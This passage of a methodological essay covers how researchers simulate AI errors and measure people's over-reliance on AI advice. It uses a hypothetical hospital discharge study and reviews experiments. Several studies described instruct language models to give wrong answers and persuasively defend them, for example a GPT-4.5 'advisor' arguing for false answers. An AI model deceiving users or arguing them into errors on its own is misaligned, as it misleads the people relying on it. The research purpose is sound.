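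This solves the wizard's problem, since the program can always compute the best move and recommend another without delay. But a second-best move in Connect 4 may only matter many turns later, and Nasir and colleagues say people can rarely tell it from the best one. Following it shows that a player is willing to take the robot's advice, but it can't count as missing an error, because the player had little chance of catching it.

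### Removing the wizard

A script lets researchers fully control the wording, place and timing of every error. Because they don't have to pay an operator, they can also recruit many participants, as in the experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers.

Scripts fail once people can ask anything, because a team can only prepare replies to the questions it expects. If a clinician types "Did you see the kidney results?" and no prepared reply fits, the script can fall back on a stock apology. *WoS* (Brüggemeier and Lalone, 2019), which describes an open-source tool for simulating speech assistants, includes such a message among the prepared replies. But every stock apology is itself an unplanned no-recognition error, and a clinician who has received four of them may check the next draft more closely.

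A live wizard can handle more of these questions but takes more work. Everyone Schlögl and colleagues interviewed had written their own software for their studies, and one estimated that a stable version took a month or more of work. Brüggemeier and Lalone reduced this work with a program that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap small computer, and that experimenters without much technical knowledge can adapt. Somebody still has to operate it in every session, and Brüggemeier and Lalone advise that this person should know how real speech assistants respond.

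Wizards also have trouble matching the output of current systems. *Design by simulation* sets as one condition that a person must be able to do the system's work in a realistic time. The handbook's example of work that fails this condition was heavy use of a database. Writing a page in a few seconds, as a language model does, fails it just as clearly unless the wizard has the page ready.

A real model can hold an open conversation at its normal speed. To produce a prompted error in the discharge study, the researchers would give the model the patient's record, tell it which dose to get wrong, and tell it what to do if the clinician asks about the dose. Because a real model would write the reply, its length, layout and tone would match a real assistant's. Writing and testing the instructions takes some work, but each additional session takes little extra work.

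The researchers give up some control in return. The model might refuse to state a wrong dose, add a warning to check it, or correct itself halfway through. It can also make errors it wasn't told to make, which can be hard to find in a long conversation, so somebody has to check the transcripts against the records before counting anything. The team only has to check a script once, before the first session.

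### What happens when a participant asks "Are you sure?"

The three arrangements differ most when a participant challenges a wrong answer. Human wizards are inconsistent even with ordinary replies. Schlögl, Doherty and Luz analysed three studies together in *Managing Consistency in Wizard of Oz Studies* and found that wizards' behaviour can vary significantly, which could affect what participants experience. The hospital team tried to prevent such variation with an agreed neutral reply, but that reply is a guess about what the finished assistant would do.

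A script always gives the same answer, and it has the same weakness. With a prompted model, the researchers have to choose whether to tell it to defend the dose, tell it to give way, or tell it neither. A model that defends every planted error might be much more persuasive than the product, and one that gives way at once would let clinicians correct errors just by asking. Before the study, the team could put the same challenge to the instructed model a hundred times, count how often it changes its answer, and repeat the test on natural errors from the uninstructed model. If the two counts differ a lot, the instructions need changing.

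### Does a model that was told to err do so in its usual way?

There is good reason to doubt that a model told to err writes as it would when making the same mistake unprompted. An instruction to get a dose wrong normally includes the right dose, or at least indicates that the dose the model has to give is false. When the model errs unprompted, nothing in its input marks the dose as wrong. The extra information could affect the text, perhaps by adding an odd hedge or a longer justification than usual.

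Prompted errors also tend to be isolated. If a model misreads a patient's weight, the dose, the volume and the advice to the family doctor may all be wrong but consistent with one another. If the model is told to change only the dose, the other figures stay correct, and an attentive clinician can spot the contradiction. The naive speech errors had a similar problem: they occurred at the right rate but without the right connections between them. Researchers also choose where to put a prompted error, much as the students did with the coconut oil.

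But participants see only the output. If a prompted error and a natural one produce the same text, and the model answers questions about them in the same way, how the error arose makes no difference to the clinician. A team can check whether the texts are alike for its own task by mixing prompted errors with natural ones from the same model and asking experienced clinicians to sort them. If the clinicians can't do better than chance, the artificial origin probably matters little for that kind of error.

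The team can also avoid telling the model to err by changing what it reads. Suppose the model receives a copy of the record with an outdated dose, while the clinician sees the current dose. The model writes its summary as usual, and if the clinician questions the dose, it answers from the record it has. The team still plants the error, but no instruction to deceive affects the model's wording. However, this method imitates only mistakes that come from bad information, not those a model makes by misreading a correct record.

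| | Live wizard | Script | Model told to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over errors | Weak if the wizard chooses them, strong if software does | Complete | Moderate, and natural errors can creep in |
| Open conversation | Possible but slow | Poor | Good |
| Reply to a challenge | Varies between wizards and sessions | Always the same, but may not fit | Depends on the instructions |
| Main cost | An operator in every session | Writing everything beforehand | Testing instructions and reading transcripts |
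| Likely flaw in the errors | Too reasonable to a human eye | Only the kinds the authors thought of | Isolated, or marked by the instruction |

### Can anyone foresee the errors of an unfinished system?

A more basic objection applies to scripts and instructions as much as to wizards. *Re-Examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design* (Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2020) traces the difficulty of designing with AI to uncertainty about what a system will be able to do and to the complexity of its output. Jansen and Colombo cite the paper on why designers struggle to make prototypes with machine learning. For a Wizard-of-Oz study, this difficulty implies that designers can't foresee a system's errors well enough to simulate them, so they may test people on mistakes the product never makes and miss the ones it does make.

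*Has Wizard of Oz Testing Passed Its Use By Date?* (2023), an anonymous position paper, questions whether a wizard can mimic a system whose behaviour nobody can predict before training it, and invites readers to try listing the ways ChatGPT might fail. The paper reports no experiment, but the exercise is fair, because a designer who had never used a language model would probably not have listed fluent citations to court cases that don't exist.

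One reply is that designers can draw errors from data instead of imagining them. Stuttle and colleagues took their confusions from data about speech sounds and got close to a real recogniser, even though the data didn't come from that recogniser. A hospital that plans to build on an existing language model can have that model draft summaries from fictional records and collect the errors. This is a good answer for a product based on a model that people can already use, but a weaker one for a future model, whose mistakes may be rarer and of other kinds.

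The handbook recommends working in rounds. Researchers start with a rough simulation, use what they learn to specify the system more exactly, and simulate it again until the two converge. The anonymous paper proposes a similar process, in which the wizard controls everything at first and by the end only overrides the trained model's occasional mistakes. This helps a team that has time for several rounds, but the most realistic measurements come last, when the design is hardest to change.

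A study can also be useful without predicting the whole mix of errors. If clinicians catch nearly all omitted medicines but few outdated doses, the hospital knows which display to improve, however often each error occurs. Jansen and Colombo similarly recommend varying the number, type and timing of errors to see how each affects users. I think this is the strongest reply to the objection, but it is only a partial one. Estimating how many errors will get past clinicians overall requires knowing the real mix, which can't be learned from studying individual errors, however carefully.

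### When a live wizard is still the best choice

A live wizard is now hard to justify as the source of errors for an assistant that gives advice in text. A script works when the advice is short, and a real model works when people need to converse. Both avoid typing delays and errors shaped by a person's sense of what a reasonable mistake looks like.

A hidden operator is still useful in robot studies, because a language model doesn't give a robot the ability to see, move and respond reliably among people. Maure and Bruno (2025) write that many applications of socially assistive robots, which help people through social interaction, still rely on a hidden operator because of unsolved technical problems. An operator can also stop a robot before a planned mistake hurts someone. Even so, it makes sense to let software decide when the robot will err and have the operator carry out the movement.

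A wizard is also useful at the start, when a team doesn't yet know what people will ask. A few sessions with a knowledgeable person as the wizard would show the hospital which questions clinicians ask a discharge assistant, and the team could then write its script or instructions around them. It shouldn't treat the detection rate from those sessions as a measurement, since the wizard would be improvising the replies.

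Finally, some participants, such as patients asking about their own medicines, need protection from what a real model might write. Schlögl and colleagues describe a role in which the wizard approves a working system's output before the user receives it. The wizard could let through the planned errors and block any others that might do harm. The finished product could make those blocked errors with nobody there to stop them, so the team should log each one and have people who are not patients try to catch it.

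## How are error detection and over-reliance turned into numbers?

Suppose that all 30 clinicians in the hospital study have reviewed their 40 drafts. The software has logged 1,200 decisions, 240 about drafts with an injected error and 960 about correct drafts. Clinicians can edit a draft as well as sign it, so the team has to define acceptance before counting anything. It treats a wrong draft as accepted if the clinician signs it with the error still there, whatever else they changed. It treats a correct draft as rejected if the clinician replaces a correct fact with something else, but not if they only change the wording.

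Under these rules, the clinicians accept 96 wrong drafts and reject 48 correct ones, which gives two basic rates:

$$\text{over-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}} = \frac{96}{240} = 40\%$$

$$\text{under-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{right outputs rejected}}{\text{all right outputs}} = \frac{48}{960} = 5\%$$

The detection rate is the remaining 60 percent of the wrong drafts. Neither rate measures what the clinicians would have done without the AI, or whether they looked at the record before signing.

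Another common measure is agreement, the share of all outputs that people accept. Here it is 1,008 out of 1,200, or 84 percent. Agreement doesn't depend on whether the outputs were right. Clinicians who caught every error and accepted every correct draft would have an agreement of 80 percent, and so would clinicians who rejected every fifth draft without reading it.

Scores that combine people's responses to right and wrong advice can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations didn't measurably help people catch errors, though a reader who saw only the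 combined score might think they had.

### How precise is the 40 percent?

The 240 encounters with an error came from only 30 clinicians, who each saw eight. Some clinicians check more carefully than others, so one person's eight decisions are likely to be similar and give less information than eight decisions by different people.

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike one person's results are. It is 0 if missing one error tells us nothing about whether the same clinician will miss the next, and 1 if every clinician catches either all of their errors or none. With $m$ errors per person, the design effect is the factor by which this similarity inflates the variance. If $\rho$ is 0.2, a value assumed here that the team would have to estimate from its own data,

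$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 7 \times 0.2 = 2.4$$

The 240 encounters are then worth about as much as $240/2.4 = 100$ independent ones, and the 95 percent confidence interval is

$$0.40 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{100}},$$

or roughly 30 to 50 percent. If the team had wrongly treated all 240 as independent, it would have reported 34 to 46 percent.

Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. Six clinicians see each error, and some errors are harder to spot than others, so results for the same error are also correlated. If that correlation were 0.1, it would add $5 \times 0.1$ to the design effect and widen the interval to about 29 to 51 percent. A statistical model can account for differences between clinicians and between errors at the same time.

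The same arithmetic helps with planning. Sixty clinicians who each met four errors would also produce 240 encounters, but with $\rho$ at 0.2 these would be equivalent to 150 independent ones instead of 100. If the hospital can find more clinicians, recruiting them is usually better than showing each one more errors.

### Did the advice change anyone's answer?

The clinicians may have made some of the 96 accepted errors even without the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) excludes such cases using a procedure from research on human advice. Participants first answer alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. The analysis leaves out cases in which the first answer already matches the advice, because they can't show whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment.

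Suppose the clinicians had read each record and written down its main facts before seeing the draft, and the totals were the same. If their notes and the draft contained the same mistake whenever both were wrong, the results might look like this.

| First answer | Draft | Cases | Final answer follows the draft | Final answer differs from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 200 | 56 | 144 |
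| Wrong | Right | 160 | 112 | 48 |
| Right | Right | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The clinicians' first answers disagreed with the draft in 360 cases. The switch fraction is the share of these in which the clinician changed to the draft's version, here $(56 + 112)/360$, or 47 percent. It measures how much the draft influenced clinicians but not whether it helped them, because it counts the 112 switches that corrected a mistake together with the 56 that introduced one.

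Schemmer and colleagues therefore use a pair of measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of initial mistakes that people correct after right advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that people keep despite wrong advice. With the formulas that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, the hospital would get

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{initial mistakes corrected after right advice}}{\text{initial mistakes followed by right advice}} = \frac{112}{160} = 70\%$$

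$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers followed by wrong advice}} = \frac{144}{200} = 72\%$$

Under the stricter definition, the over-reliance rate is then 28 percent instead of 40. The under-reliance rate rises, because clinicians rejected only 5 percent of all correct drafts but 30 percent of those that contradicted a mistake of their own. Most correct drafts confirmed what the clinician already thought, so the 5 percent figure is a poor measure of how people respond to correction.

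The two measures leave out the 40 shared mistakes, all of which reach the family doctor. A hospital that wants to know how many errors get through needs the 40 percent figure, while a designer who wants to know how often the assistant misleads people needs the 28 percent figure. The two measures also depend on how good people are at the task. An expert who makes few initial mistakes contributes few cases to RAIR, and those cases are likely to be hard, so comparing experts with novices partly means comparing results on different drafts.

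### One word, several measures

Researchers haven't settled on any of these measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten used the basic view of accepting or rejecting right and wrong advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a "dominance" view, based on whether the technology's influence helps or harms the final decision. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance, while ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of the final decision, but researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether the advice misled anyone.

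The same behaviour can have opposite-sounding names. When a person starts out wrong and switches to correct advice, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, but under the dominance view it is "beneficial over-reliance".

Over-reliance also has more than one formula. Raees and Papangelis define it in their text as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in their appendix counts only the cases where people changed a right first answer to a wrong one, and divides that count by all initial disagreements. In the hospital that would be 56 out of 360, or 16 percent. The same clinicians could have an over-reliance rate of 40, 28 or 16 percent, depending on the formula. If a study publishes the counts in a table like the one above, readers can work out whichever rate they need.

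### What asking first does to the answer

Twenty of the 22 studies asked participants for an answer before showing the advice, in at least some of their experiments. That answer provides a baseline, but a clinician who has just worked out a dose may defend it or be more alert. The request can also reveal where the errors are. If the hospital asked only for the blood thinner dose, clinicians would know what to check, so the invented version asks for all the main facts.

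There is some evidence that it matters whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's recommendation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation together with the question, and others made a prediction first. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, people who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

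In ordinary work, nobody at the hospital would write down the facts before reading a draft. A study that asks clinicians to do so measures a more deliberate way of working than the hospital plans to use, and may make the assistant look safer than it is. The team could instead have a separate group of clinicians summarise the records without AI. Their mistakes would provide a baseline for the group as a whole without disturbing anyone's review, but wouldn't show which individual decisions the AI changed. Having each clinician work without AI on an earlier day would provide a baseline for each person, but would double the work.

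### Better at spotting errors, or just readier to reject?

A new display might raise the detection rate just by making people more suspicious of every output. Signal detection theory separates this readiness to reject outputs from the ability to tell wrong ones from right ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

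The theory assumes that each draft gives the clinician an impression of how wrong it is. Wrong drafts look worse than correct ones on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The clinician rejects any draft that looks worse than a threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages.

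As in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that oversee other AI, a hit is the rejection of an error and a false alarm is the rejection of correct work. If $H$ and $F$ are the rates of hits and false alarms, and $z$ converts a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve, the usual formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also sets out, give

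$$d' = z(H) - z(F) = z(0.60) - z(0.05) = 0.25 + 1.64 \approx 1.90$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.25 - 1.64) \approx 0.70$$

A sensitivity of 0 would mean clinicians couldn't tell wrong drafts from right ones at all. A positive criterion means they lean towards accepting drafts.

A warning that changed only the criterion could raise clinicians' detection rate to 80 percent, but they would then reject about 15 percent of the correct drafts, or 140 instead of 48. A better display that let them catch 80 percent of the errors while still rejecting only 5 percent of the correct drafts would raise sensitivity to about 2.49. Both changes give the same detection rate, but only the display makes clinicians better at telling wrong drafts from correct ones. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that some remedies for over-reliance increase under-reliance, including cognitive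 forcing, which pushes people to think before they accept an AI's answer. A shift in the criterion would also reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance.

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains. If $p$ is the error rate, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

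$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a missed error}}\right)$$

If 20 percent of drafts are wrong, and missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct draft, $c^{*}$ is 0.73, so the clinicians' 0.70 would be almost ideal. If missing an error is ten times as bad, $c^{*}$ falls to −0.48. At that threshold, clinicians would catch 92 percent of the errors but also reject about a third of the correct drafts. So we can't conclude from an over-reliance rate of 40 percent alone that people are too accepting.

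These formulas need care with small counts. A clinician who catches all eight errors has a hit rate of 1, for which $z$ is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, so 8 out of 8 becomes 8.5 out of 9. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones.

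Pooling everyone's counts, as in the hospital calculation, also distorts the result when people have different criteria. For example, two clinicians who each have a sensitivity of 2, but have criteria of 0 and 1, would have a combined sensitivity of 1.78. The formulas also assume that people's impressions of wrong drafts vary as much as their impressions of right ones, which can't be tested with one pair of rates.

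### The Paderborn experiments

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) uses a Bayesian version of signal detection theory that deals with some of these problems. At Paderborn University and online, 131 people sorted 216 images, first alone and then with advice from a mock AI. In the laboratory version, the second round took place one to ten days after the first. Some people sorted geometric shapes into two types according to rules they had to work out from examples. The others decided whether pictures of faces and objects were real or AI-generated.

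The advice was right about 90 percent of the time for the first three blocks of 24 images. Its accuracy then dropped to 75, 60 and 45 percent in successive blocks, before returning to 90 percent for the last three. Both groups had read that the AI was very good but could make errors. One group was also told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

Each participant saw far less wrong advice than right advice, so estimates for wrong advice are less certain. The Bayesian model produces a range of plausible values, which widens when data are scarce. It also assumes participants in each group vary around a common average, which keeps a few lucky answers from producing an extreme estimate for one person.

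Sensitivity in these experiments measures how well people sorted the images, not how well they told wrong advice from right. It averaged 0.95 when people worked alone and 1.83 with advice. It was 2.46 with right advice and 0.28 with wrong advice, well below the unaided average. Peters and Scharlau reason that people who relied on the AI appropriately would improve with right advice and stay about the same with wrong advice. These participants followed both kinds to some extent.

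The instruction to be cautious didn't help. Wrong advice lowered sensitivity by 0.64 in the cautioned group and 0.68 in the other, a difference that could be zero. Right advice raised it by 1.4 and 1.5 respectively, a small but statistically credible disadvantage for the cautioned group. Sensitivity fell during the bad blocks and then recovered fully. Reported trust also fell but did not recover, so a questionnaire at the end would have been a poor measure of what people were doing.

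The paper's counts also show how much the choice of measure matters. Participants accepted 45 percent of the wrong advice. When advice contradicted their answer from the first session, they switched to it only about 35 percent of the time if that answer was right, and about 74 percent of the time if it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, these switching rates correspond to an RSR of about 65 percent and a RAIR of about 74 percent.

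### Is it a failing to accept an error nobody could catch?

The Paderborn participants accepted 45 percent of the wrong advice, but they were still more accurate with the mock AI's help than without it. The same counts show that they were right on about two thirds of the images when they worked alone and 79 percent with help, while the AI was right on about 80 percent. If they had accepted all of its advice, they would have scored slightly higher, but their over-reliance rate would have been 100 percent.

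The basic definition treats every accepted error as a failing, whether or not the person could have spotted it. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. If all errors are random, the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI.

The hospital team avoided part of this problem by making every error visible in the on-screen record. A clinician could still miss an error, either by never opening the medicines list or by reading it and misjudging a complicated dose. The software could log which parts of the record each clinician opened before signing, so that the team could report skipped checks separately from failed ones. A reminder might help with skipped checks, while failed ones may need a clearer display or more training.

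Guo and colleagues measure how far people's decisions fall short of the best they could make with the information they have. Their framework treats the final decision as a choice between a person's own answer and the AI's. The reliance level is how often the person chooses the AI's answer when the two differ. Over-reliance means choosing it more often than an ideal decision-maker would, so accepting a particular wrong answer isn't over-reliance in itself.

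The framework compares four scores. With one point for each correct summary, the figures from the invented table would be:

- $B = 1{,}056$, the clinicians' actual score.
- $R_{\varnothing} = 1{,}000$, the better score of two simple policies, always keeping the first answer (1,000) or always following the draft (960).
- $R = 1{,}160$, the score for choosing correctly every time the first answer and the draft differ. The 40 shared mistakes remain.
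- $R^m = 1{,}152$, the best possible score for someone who follows the draft in 168 of the 360 disagreements, as the clinicians did. The draft is right in only 160 of these, so eight choices have to be wrong.

Guo and colleagues then split the shortfall in two:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_{\varnothing}} = \frac{8}{160} = 5\%$$

$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_{\varnothing}} = \frac{96}{160} = 60\%$$

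The clinicians follow the draft in 47 percent of disagreements, close to the ideal 44 percent, but often in the wrong cases. Telling them to trust the assistant less would therefore recover very little, while showing the relevant line of the record beside each dose might recover much more. This calculation pools all the clinicians, so those who follow the draft too often cancel out those who follow it too rarely. Guo and colleagues use each person's own reliance level instead, which could reveal a larger reliance loss.

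A reanalysis of real data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern. People in the experiment answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers to the wrong questions.

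The framework can also show that an experiment was a poor test of human-AI teamwork. Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews and found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting them.

Its results depend on knowing what an ideal decision-maker could achieve. In the hospital study, the record contains the correct answer, so a perfect score on the disagreements is a fair standard. Nobody could predict every re-arrest from a defendant's profile, so Guo and colleagues give an upper and a lower estimate of the ideal score. The upper estimate assumes that the outcome of each case can be known, while the lower one groups similar cases and finds the best choice for each group.

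The framework also requires a separate human answer, so it has the same problem as asking people to answer first. It doesn't fit people who combine their own answer with the AI's, as a clinician might when rewriting a paragraph. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that, in practice, a change that reduces one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

The framework can give mistakes different weights, whereas the over-reliance rate counts a follow-up appointment at the wrong clinic and a doubled dose of blood thinner as one accepted error each. If the hospital assigned a much larger loss to the dose, clinicians who caught every wrong dose but missed most of the wrong clinics would score well, even with an over-reliance rate of 40 percent.

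## How often do people accept wrong advice from a simulated or manipulated assistant?

Published rates of accepting wrong advice range from 8 to 96 percent. Doctors with limited trust in a simulated diagnostic aid accepted 8 percent of its wrong diagnoses. When a chatbot that had been right four times in a row then argued for something false, students gave in 96 percent of the time. Much of this gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted and how they chose the questions.

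None of the experiments described here used a live wizard. The researchers gave a real language model hidden instructions, replayed its earlier answers, or had software supply the advice. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin tabulate how the errors arose in 18 studies of AI advice, and no hidden operator appears in their table.

### Four times in five, among those who asked

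Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give and briefly explain either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle.

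People who consulted the model when it was wrong adopted its answer 79.8 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reported that people accept wrong AI answers 80 percent of the time. But participants opened the chat on only 52.8 percent of the puzzles where the model would have given a wrong answer, so they followed wrong advice on about 42 percent of those puzzles.

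Even 42 percent overstates the model's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach on their own. Participants without the chat solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles, while those with a faulty model available solved 31.5 percent. The faulty model therefore lowered the group's score by about 14 percentage points, or just under a third of the puzzles it would otherwise have solved. This is close to the stricter definition of over-reliance, though only for the group as a whole.

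Access to the model also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave then tested whether time pressure, money and feedback changed these rates. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but barely changed how often they followed wrong advice when they consulted the assistant (72.3 percent, against 74.6 percent without a limit). Money and feedback had more effect in the third experiment, where some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the assistant and its advice was wrong, they rejected it 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the control group.

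The incentives doubled the rate at which people rejected bad advice, but paid participants also did much better without any AI. On the one puzzle that each person solved alone, accuracy was 64.2 percent with money and feedback and 42.4 percent without. With a faulty model available, accuracy was 45.5 and 30.7 percent. The faulty model therefore reduced accuracy by a similar proportion in both groups, somewhat under 30 percent.

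### People who would have said "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could leave any question unanswered, as people can in ordinary life.

The researchers chose questions about details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did. It answered live in the first experiment. In the later ones, a script showed participants one of three answers recorded from the model, so the errors were still natural ones.

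When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2 percent for people with access to it. The last experiment, which shows where the difference came from, displayed the AI's answer automatically. In some conditions, people gained $0.10 for a right answer and lost $0.10 for a wrong one. The percentage of wrong answers in this table is what remains after subtracting the published percentages of right and declined answers from 100.

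| | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| AI, no money at stake | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| AI, money at stake | 14% | 7% | 79% |

Without money at stake, the AI's answers raised the share of wrong answers by 54 percentage points. The share of right answers fell by 20 points, and the share of questions people declined to answer fell by 34. A study that forces everyone to answer would miss the drop in declining, which matters in practice because a clinician who admits to not knowing a dose will look it up.

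Marcoccia and colleagues did not report how often a wrong answer matched the AI's, so 92 percent isn't an acceptance rate. Still, people without AI were wrong on only 38 percent of the questions, so the additional errors probably came from the advice. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence without stakes was 29.6 out of 100 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with AI.

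When people had to request the advice, small payments made them do so slightly less often. They requested it for 4.9 of the six questions when answers were worth money, compared with 5.4 when they weren't. But anyone who hadn't seen the film could only check the advice by leaving the survey, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone did.

### Errors inside a longer piece of work

People who write with a chatbot accept or reject dozens of details at once. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They had 77 people from two universities do three tasks with a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to give wrong information. Participants worked in their own web browsers, with the task on one half of the screen and the model on the other, while an extension recorded their clicks, scrolling,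 typing and pasting.

In the survival quiz, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness to someone stranded on the moon or in a desert. They did one scenario with the model and the other without it. The researchers wrote a wrong ranking for each scenario and told the model to stick to it and justify it when asked. On the moon, the model ranked a box of matches third, while experts ranked it last because there is no air for a flame. Items in the planted moon ranking were on average about five places from where the experts put them, roughly the same as in a shuffled list. The errors were therefore large, although the model's explanations may have made them sound reasonable.

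The second task was to summarise a 700-word article about sneezing. The model's instructions contained 11 altered facts. One was that sneezing flushes out cells, while the article says particulates. Participants could consult the article but could not search the web. For the third task, they planned a trip to Copenhagen and could search the web. The model's suggestions included 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices and places that aren't in the city.

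For the summary and the trip plan, the researchers scored over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. For the quiz, they subtracted each person's error score without the model from their error score with it, then rescaled the differences so that the lowest in the sample became 0 and the highest became 1.

The quiz scores rank participants but don't measure how much anyone relied on the model, because someone would have scored 1 even if everyone had nearly ignored it. Participants did rank the items significantly worse with the model than without it in both scenarios, so the planted rankings had some effect. The scores for the other two tasks are proportions, which can be interpreted directly, but Liu and colleagues show them only as histograms. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives an average, so there is no overall retention rate to quote.

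An average would also have been hard to interpret. A short summary may have no room for 11 particular facts, and someone who lists five sights in Copenhagen can't include 20 false details about other places. An error left out for lack of space is scored as if the person had caught it. A detection rate would need to count only the errors that each person saw and had reason to use.

The study's main aim was to find out what over-reliance looks like while it is happening. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used a neural network to group similar stretches, and checked which groups came from people with high or low scores. Five patterns emerged:

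- **Copying and pasting.** In the trip task, people with high scores pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text as it was. People with low scores pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
- **Reading first.** People with low scores on the summary and the trip tended to spend the opening of the task reading the instructions or the article.
- **Going back to the model.** In the quiz, some people with high scores looked at the model's answer before placing each item. Those with low scores read it once and then ranked the items themselves.
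- **Editing.** In the summary, people with high scores scrolled quickly to a large area of the page and pasted a long passage. People with low scores placed the cursor precisely and changed individual words.
- **Hesitating.** Nine people with high scores in the quiz paused for a long time, then typed and deleted a question to the model. One of the high scorers reported having argued with it about a disagreement until "it convinced me."

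The last pattern is the most surprising, because a designer might take a pause and a follow-up question as signs of healthy scepticism. These people noticed that something was off, then asked the model that had made the error. This was an especially bad way to check, because the model had been instructed to defend its errors. The copying pattern is less informative than it seems, because anyone who pastes whole paragraphs without editing them also copies the errors.

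The set-up also encouraged reliance. The researchers limited each task to 15 minutes so that participants would need the model's help to finish. They told participants to use the model and said their pay might drop if they didn't take the work seriously. Checking all 20 false details about Copenhagen would have allowed at most 45 seconds for each, with no time left to write the plan.

### Does a record of mistakes put people off?

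*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", which was GPT-4.5 instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, true or false. After each conversation, the students answered the question again and learned the correct answer.

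The adviser was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer. It persuaded 95 percent of the students who had received only correct advice and 61 percent of those who had received only wrong advice. This happened even though the consent form mentioned deception and the instructions told students that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

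The fifth question was one that the student had been very unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of students would have switched by chance, so the 61 percent should be compared with that baseline. In the fourth conversation, about a question the student had felt sure of, the always-wrong adviser succeeded only 35 percent of the time when it disagreed with the student. Its record was already poor by then, so the rise to 61 percent probably reflects the students' uncertainty about the final question.

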